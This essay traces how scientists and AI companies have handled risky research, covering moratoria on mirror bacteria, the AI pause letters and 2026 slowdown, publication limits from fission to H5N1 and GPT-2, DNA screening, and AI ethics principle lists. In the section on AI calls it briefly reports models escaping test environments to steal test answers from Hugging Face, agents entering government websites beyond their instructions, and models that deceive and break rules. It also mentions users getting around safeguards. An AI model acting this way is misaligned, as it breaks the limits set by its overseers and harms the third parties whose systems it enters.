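The response has mostly been meetings and recommendations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit supported by philanthropic money, brings researchers together to discuss the matter. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted conferences in 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can advise governments but cannot stop a laboratory, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

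Almost everyone in the discussion accepts a halt to making a mirror organism, but scientists still disagree about whether the halt should cover the mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome would be valuable for making drugs, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Prohibiting only the finished organism would not restrict chemists' work for years, but it would allow most of the research that leads to one. It is too early to count the halt as a success, since nobody has yet been able to make a mirror organism.

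### The calls about AI

The first call to pause AI came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts should write shared safety protocols, according to the letter.

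More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues also declined to sign, objecting that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

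No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but this seems to have reflected the company's own schedule. In May Google announced that it was training its next large model, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

The heads of those same three companies did sign the next statement, two months later. In its single sentence, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, urged the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI could cause human extinction, as with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, were among the first several hundred signers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known researcher to reject the premise. The statement included no specific demands, which is largely why rivals could agree on it. That July, seven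 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible within a year, and companies kept training AI models throughout this period.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a broader coalition. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the first signers, as well as Prince Harry, the Vatican's AI expert, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser.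 The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. It also noted that in a poll released with the letter, about two in three US adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until it was proved safe and controllable.

The heads of the leading AI companies again did not sign the statement. A month earlier, Altman had predicted that superintelligence could arrive within five years. Development sped up after the statement, and by June 2026 Anthropic's model was writing 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor. Anthropic now wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

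The pressure then came from inside the industry. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A few days later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone had slowed down.

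Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in the words quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He was careful to add that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders should confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

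- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

The essay collected no signatures, but within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that nobody in China was making a similar call. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise people would know the call was a bid to have regulation written in their favour. President Trump was not persuaded, saying that "whoever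 wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears about things that "won't happen" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

Seventeen days after the essay, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms: press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

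Individual companies nevertheless stopped some work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training stage of its next model until at least January and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He stressed that no security incident had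 prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The delay from such steps depends heavily on their scope. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated their effects using its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that delaying one training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait for every new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The model is speculative and its estimates have wide error margins, but comparing them is still useful, because researchers who cannot train one model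 can spend the six weeks on better methods for the next.

### The case against pausing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons include most of the arguments critics of a pause have made since 2023.

One reason to oppose a pause is that it could delay medical cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year halt would lead to a great many deaths. Supporters of a pause answer that the cures would still arrive, but losing control of a superhuman system would be irreversible. They also dispute how much a well-drawn prohibition would delay cures. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in RTHK's report that people want powerful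 tools for science and medicine, and that these differ from AI designed to replace people. The length of the delay depends on whether such narrower tools could find the cures. If curing most diseases takes a system that outperforms the best biologists at everything, the prohibition would forbid the system needed to cure them.

The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, chiefly over China, before projects under the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He hopes that a slowdown would give safety research "even an extra year or two", but if the lead resembles the 3 to 12 months that Bengio and colleagues put between the frontier and open-weight models, it would allow a year at most. Lifland accepts the premise about China but argues that it makes an international agreement necessary, because making superintelligence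 safe would probably take many years of slower progress and no American lead is that long. In Lifland's view, the United States should pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

That plan risks part of the lead for a chance at a deal. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how China's government would respond and how hard one expects the safety problem to be. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. The complaint seems fair for the opening of Amodei's essay,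 and the case against pausing depends heavily on that view.

Critics have also objected that the calls don't define when a pause should end. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months but no test for whether that had been enough. Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He no longer makes this objection, since current models deceive and break rules, and researchers can study them doing it. The 2025 statement has conditions but does not specify who would judge them, how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether a poll would count as public buy-in. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised it for giving no details of how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied, according to the Center for AI Safety, that agreeing on a goal leads people to work out the details.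 The genome-editing debate offers his view some support, since the 2015 summit's conditions were just as vague and a detailed proposal followed in 2019, though only after the twins had been born in China.

Finally, a worldwide prohibition would need someone with the power to inspect data centres and shut them down. Critics fear that such an authority could be abused, or that whoever won an exemption would hold the only advanced AI. Sacks's suspicion that leading companies would write limits newcomers can't afford to meet is a milder version of this worry. Supporters reply that the AI race also concentrates power, in a few companies that no voter chose. The signers of the 2025 statement listed the loss of freedom and civil liberties among their reasons, and BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes Bengio as wanting the public to have "a much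 stronger say". Both dangers are real. The danger from the authority probably depends on how narrow its job is, since an inspector who may only count chips is much less frightening than one who may decide what people compute.

### Why biologists stopped and AI companies mostly did not

The table lists the calls for a halt or a slowdown, including the one from 1974. It leaves out the extinction statement because that statement called for neither.

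| Call | Activity to stop | Who could break the halt | What would reveal a breach | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | A small field of biologists | Colleagues and publications | An evaluation of the hazards, or better containment |
| Genome editing, 2019 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Skilled teams with access to a fertility clinic | A birth, or a talkative colleague | About five years, then conditions set for each country |
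| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Making the organism, and research aimed at it | A few laboratories, and none for about a decade | Grant applications and publications | Compelling evidence of safety |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | A few companies | No agreed method | At least six months |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | A few companies, and later perhaps states | No agreed method | Scientific consensus and public support |
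| Slowdown, 2026 | None; progress slows | Companies in democracies, and their rivals elsewhere | Evaluators inside the companies | No stated end |

The gain from carrying on explains more of the difference than the number of people who have to stop, since there are fewer frontier AI companies than fertility clinics. A mirror bacterium would give its maker almost nothing that safer chemistry could not provide, so the gain in the worked example's terms is close to zero and even weak detection is enough to deter. An edited baby offered fame to one ambitious scientist, who took the chance when the penalty was unclear. Governments then raised the penalty. A leading AI company that stopped for six months in 2023 would have given up customers, investors and perhaps its lead, while one that ignored the letter faced no penalty, so the chance of detection made no difference.

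It also mattered whether the people calling for a pause would have to stop their own work. The signers of the 1974 letter gave up their own experiments, as did the virologists who paused bird flu research in 2012. Adamala did the same in 2024. The 2023 letter came mostly from people who were not training large models, and the people who were training them did not sign.

That changed in 2026, when the heads of the companies asked for the slowdown themselves. They have since held back their own work for weeks or months, more than any earlier call achieved. But each company chose its own pause, and OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own confidence. A longer halt would require companies to give up far more. It would also need a way to tell whether rivals have stopped and someone able to impose serious penalties for a breach, and no AI call has yet obtained either.

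## Rules on what to publish and who gets access

Unlike a moratorium, publication and access rules let research continue, but they limit who can see the results or use what it produces.

Publishing a result lets other scientists find its mistakes and build on what is right, and it lets people threatened by a hazard prepare for it. But a published paper or computer file also reaches the few people who want to cause harm, and it can't be recalled. The danger depends on what else those people would need. Someone who downloads a program for breaking into computers needs only a target, while a would-be bomb maker who reads a physics paper still needs uranium and a factory.

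Researchers and companies have tried five ways of holding something back:

- Withholding means not publishing at all.
- Redaction means publishing the finding without the details that someone would need to repeat it.
- Delay means publishing everything later, ideally after somebody has made use of the time. Security researchers, for example, commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public.
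- Staged release means putting out weaker versions first and watching how people use them.
- Vetted access means giving the full version only to people who have shown who they are and why they need it.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis, tried to organise secrecy about nuclear fission before any government took an interest. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), news reached New York in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, a physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

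In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. His reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe the letter as a plea not to publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, Szilard was more tentative at the time and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

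The Columbia group had found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who then asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's paper. At the end of March, their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support.

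Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, was promoted by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit and the money that came with it, and a mistaken press report had led them to think Americans had already announced their discovery. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

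Physicists adopted secrecy a year later, after war had broken out. In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates the proposal to April, and Weart dates it to about June.) The government took no part in the arrangement. Papers the committee held back would keep their original dates, and their authors would get public credit later, which addressed one of Joliot's worries.

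By then much, but not all, of the science was public. Columbia had withheld Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Late secrecy could still help because a bomb depended on many discoveries, and most of the people in America who could make the next ones now wanted to keep them secret.

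### The bird flu papers

In 2011 biologists faced a similar choice in peacetime. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review them before publication.

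The board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the findings but leave out details that could help someone misuse them. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. No system for this existed, and someone would have had to decide which laboratories and ministries worldwide qualified. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system was impractical and recommended full publication.

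Meanwhile, on 20 January, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a 60-day pause to allow time for discussion, as CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets.

In late March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts and reversed its decision. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought the findings might help health officials recognise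 dangerous strains in the wild, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful results.

The six dissenters saw the same data but thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and that its benefits were unlikely to arrive soon. They also thought that viruses in nature might evolve along other paths, so focusing on the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. The board was split partly over how dangerous the altered virus was, a technical question it had to judge from two manuscripts and a closed meeting.

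The Dutch government then required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and both papers had appeared by the end of June 2012.

The pause in research on modified H5N1 viruses lasted a year. Forty scientists ended it on 23 January 2013 and supported resuming work only in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). The researchers themselves judged whether that condition had been met. But the pause gave the US government time to draft funding rules, which it issued a month later.

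### From the manuscript to the grant

Both sides of the board agreed that review should start before a manuscript is finished. By then the experiment is over, and colleagues and reviewers know the result. US policy therefore moved the main decision to the grant application.

| Date | US rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Agencies review work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
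| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | The health department reviews plans to make H5N1 spread between mammals |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Agencies stop paying for work that makes flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| December 2017 | Pandemic pathogen review | The health department may fund such work again after review |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One policy covers dual-use and pandemic pathogen research |
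| May 2025 | Executive order | Agencies suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function work at all |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax, rather than anything in the two flu papers. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the rules up to 2024 and thinks one early criterion mattered most: researchers could create a dangerous pathogen only if something like it could plausibly appear anyway. Without that criterion, a laboratory could be the only likely source of the outbreak it was preparing for. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the criterion.

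The rules also became more cautious about publication. The 2013 framework required that researchers expect to share results "broadly", and the 2017 guidance changed this to communicating them "responsibly".

The reviews probably missed some research they should have covered. The health department assessed only four projects in seven years under the 2017 rules, but in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein notes that either the respondents had misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

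The current policy still leaves publication mostly to authors and editors. Before the review body considers borderline work, the researchers must write a plan for limiting its risks, which may include warning a journal before submitting a paper. If a journal asks, the researchers must describe the precautions they took. The United States Government says it does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

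The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the banned categories are too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects the National Institutes of Health (NIH) flagged in June 2025 remain suspended until agencies finish their guidance.

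### GPT-2 and the conference statements

AI researchers had published almost everything until February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text in fairly fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only the smallest of four versions. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let outside research groups study the larger versions.

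Releasing the model in stages produced some useful measurements. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model added little danger from more believable text. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics complained that the company had exaggerated the danger and kept academics from checking its results.

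OpenAI did not really control the timing. In August two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Staged release had provided about six months, enough to study a weak model but not enough to prepare society for a dangerous one. Nobody could tell from it whether caution had prevented any harm, since the full model turned out to be fairly harmless. OpenAI let customers use its next model, GPT-3, through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse and cut people off.

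From 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its potential effects on society, good and bad, so that authors would consider them. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work.

In 2021, Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements. Authors discussed topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed greatly in how specific they were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues then collected the statements from all of that year's papers. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what authors write.

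In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research ethics, and let authors discuss harms wherever they fit in the paper. Later versions include a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The checklist has more specific questions, but authors can answer "no" with a justification and still publish. Like the flu board's review, it also comes after the work is done.

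Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes something closer to a publication rule, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to share. Navaie also found that sharing research openly does not guarantee that others will check it. None of the ten AI alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim.

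### Protein design and DNA orders

Biologists who use AI to design proteins have mostly kept publishing their methods and tried to control a later step, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Their programs propose new proteins for medicines and materials, but could also help someone design a toxin. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists, including Frances Arnold and David Baker, both now Nobel laureates, signed voluntary commitments. The list later grew to more than 170. Signatories promised to evaluate the risks of their systems, to report worrying practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards.

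The idea behind the last promise is that a design on a computer cannot infect or poison anyone. To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA that codes for it. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. US funding rules make a similar distinction. They do not prohibit purely computational design unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the ban applies once somebody proposes to make a dangerous agent.

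The 2024 commitments included no inspections or penalties, and nobody appears to have published purchase records that would show whether signatories comply. The commitments also rely on screening that can miss dangerous orders. In a test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten versions most likely to work.

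The Microsoft team's paper also used the kind of controlled access that the flu board called for in 2012. Readers get the main findings but have to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, for the sensitive data. Controlling access is probably easier for one dataset than it would have been for two flu papers that health officials around the world urgently wanted to read.

Screening was voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first efforts to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how the US government came to require recipients of its life-science grants to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. By 13 July 2027,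 federally funded buyers must use suppliers that adhere to the new national policy, according to an NIH notice of 13 November 2026 summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*. The deadline for purchases of DNA-making machines to comply is 11 October 2027, and older NIH requirements apply in the meantime.

For signatories with US grants, a voluntary promise has therefore become a funding condition. Privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), whose signers included life scientists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. One US Senate bill, described in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and would test their systems through audits and attempts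 to trick them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted that the European Commission had included screening in its own biotechnology proposal.

### Open weights and vetted access

A company that releases a model's weights gives up the control that OpenAI kept over GPT-3, even if it vets the recipients. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Vetting works much better when the model stays on the company's own servers.

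Supporters of open release point out that outside scientists can study an open-weight model without asking its developer's permission. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can withdraw it. Open models also keep a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines and other software. They judged the research at the time insufficient to measure it.

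That reply was stronger when models mostly repeated what a search engine could find. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to weapons, and that open-weight models have played a part in many misuse incidents. Users can remove an open model's safeguards fairly easily, and the developer cannot monitor abuse or correct a mistake once the weights have spread.

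Developers can reduce the risk before release. In August 2025 OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version stayed below its own danger threshold, and released the original. Other developers remove hazardous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this the hardest safeguard to undo afterwards. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability with further training, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

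Much of the disagreement is about what defenders can do in the 3 to 12 months before open models catch up with the frontier. In cybersecurity, that may be long enough to find and fix the worst flaws in important software, if the owners install the fixes. Vaccines and better DNA screening take longer, so the case for holding back is stronger in biology. An open release that adds little to models already available is much easier to justify than one that advances the frontier.

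Vetted access is one way of using those months. Anthropic offers a safeguarded model to everyone and the Mythos version to approved organisations, so defenders can use abilities that the company withholds from the public. This only works if the safeguards on the public version hold, and Bengio and colleagues warn that users can consistently get around the biological and chemical safeguards on current models. The company also chooses whom to approve. A large hospital or security firm can probably pass its checks more easily than an independent researcher, who may be just as likely to find the next flaw.

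## Lists of ethical principles

A list of ethical principles is far more general than an access rule, which specifies the customers a company should refuse. The people who build or use a technology have to work out how to apply the principles. Scientists, companies and governments have written hundreds of such lists for AI. One of the earliest came out of a conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA.

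### The making of the Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2017 conference as a sequel to one it had held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, when the institute was less than a year old. The Puerto Rico meeting led to an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of that research. The 2017 meeting was meant to settle whether people in AI shared any view of how to manage the technology.

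The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar conference produced its list of AI principles. The organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions and reduced it to draft principles. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, added some principles and wrote competing versions of several. The organisers then asked the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only the principles that had the support of at least 90%. Twenty-three passed, after discussions that Gizmodo described as often contentious.

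More than 100 people attended, so about a dozen could block any principle. This favours wording that hardly anyone could reject. Under Principle 19, "Capability Caution", "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the list and agreed with this principle because he thought scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions about anything. But he disliked the implication that superhuman AI might arrive soon, and thought such talk distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, read the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

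Neither man's own view could have made the list. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 attendees, 50 expect superhuman AI within decades, 35 doubt it and 15 are unsure. A principle telling developers to prepare for superhuman AI would get at most 65 votes, and one telling them to concentrate on present harms would get at most 50. A warning against strong assumptions may pass with 95 votes, because both camps can support it without changing what they do. Similarly, the principle that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided" is acceptable both to a campaigner for a ban and to a general who thinks the best way to avoid a race is to be far ahead.

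The rule did have an advantage, which is that nobody could dismiss the result as the programme of one faction. The principles fall into three groups:

| Group | Numbers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1–5 | Fund research on beneficial uses; cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety |
| Ethics and values | 6–18 | Make it possible to find out why a system caused harm; let people control the data they generate; share the economic gains broadly |
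| Longer-term issues | 19–23 | Plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact; develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |

CSER (2017), a Cambridge University research centre that took part, counted over 1,500 signatures by the end of that month. Signers include Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk. The resolution reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others as having signed by the summer of 2023. The Future of Life Institute now displays the same total, 5,720, with its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), so the list seems to have gained no signatures in the last three years. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence has more than 106,000 signatures.

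### The endorsement in California

In August 2018 the California State Senate voted 39 to 0 for a resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). No one in the Assembly had voted against it. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles do not establish enforceable policies.

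A resolution of this type records the legislature's opinion, which people who later want a law can cite. It does not require developers to do anything or commit legislators to pass anything. In 2023 the Assembly took up an almost identical text. It expresses support for the principles as "guiding values", and its only instruction is that a clerk send copies to the sponsor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis written for the hearing, records that no organisation had registered support or opposition. Companies lobby hard against rules that would cost them money, so their silence suggests that the resolution demanded little of them. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0, and it then lapsed in a Senate committee.

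In another resolution from the same summer, reproduced by CalMatters (2023), the legislature went slightly further and committed itself to "examining and implementing" the five principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in its own laws and policies. The resolution did not specify which laws or set a deadline.

### Other lists, and the surveys that count them

The Montréal Declaration of 2018 partly overlaps with the Asilomar list but came out of public workshops, which the University of Montreal held over about a year with several hundred citizens as well as experts. Its ten principles include solidarity, democratic participation and sustainable development, and do not mention superintelligence.

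The engineers' association IEEE took a more technical approach. Several hundred people contributed to its *Ethically Aligned Design*, which had two drafts before the first full edition in 2019. It lists eight general principles, including transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse, followed by long chapters of recommendations. IEEE also began writing technical standards on the same themes. In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) discusses IEEE alongside the EU, the United States and China, and highlights this practical guidance as IEEE's contribution.

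By 2019 there were enough lists for researchers to start counting them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 documents from companies, research institutions and public bodies. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises how many of the documents mentioned each of the 11 values they found:

| Value | Share of documents |
|---|---|
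| Transparency | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% |
| Avoiding harm | 71% |
| Responsibility | 71% |
| Privacy | 56% |
| Doing good | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 40% |
| Trust | 33% |
| Sustainability | 17% |
| Dignity | 15% |
| Solidarity | 7% |

No value appeared in every document. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents were converging on the first five values but differed substantially on what these meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. The sample was also biased, since it included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

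In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues found much the same in a larger review of 200 guidelines, which they sorted under 17 principles. Transparency again came first, followed by reliability and safety, then fairness. These surveys measure what institutions are willing to publish, so a value can rank first even if no one has acted on it.

### Whether codes change behaviour

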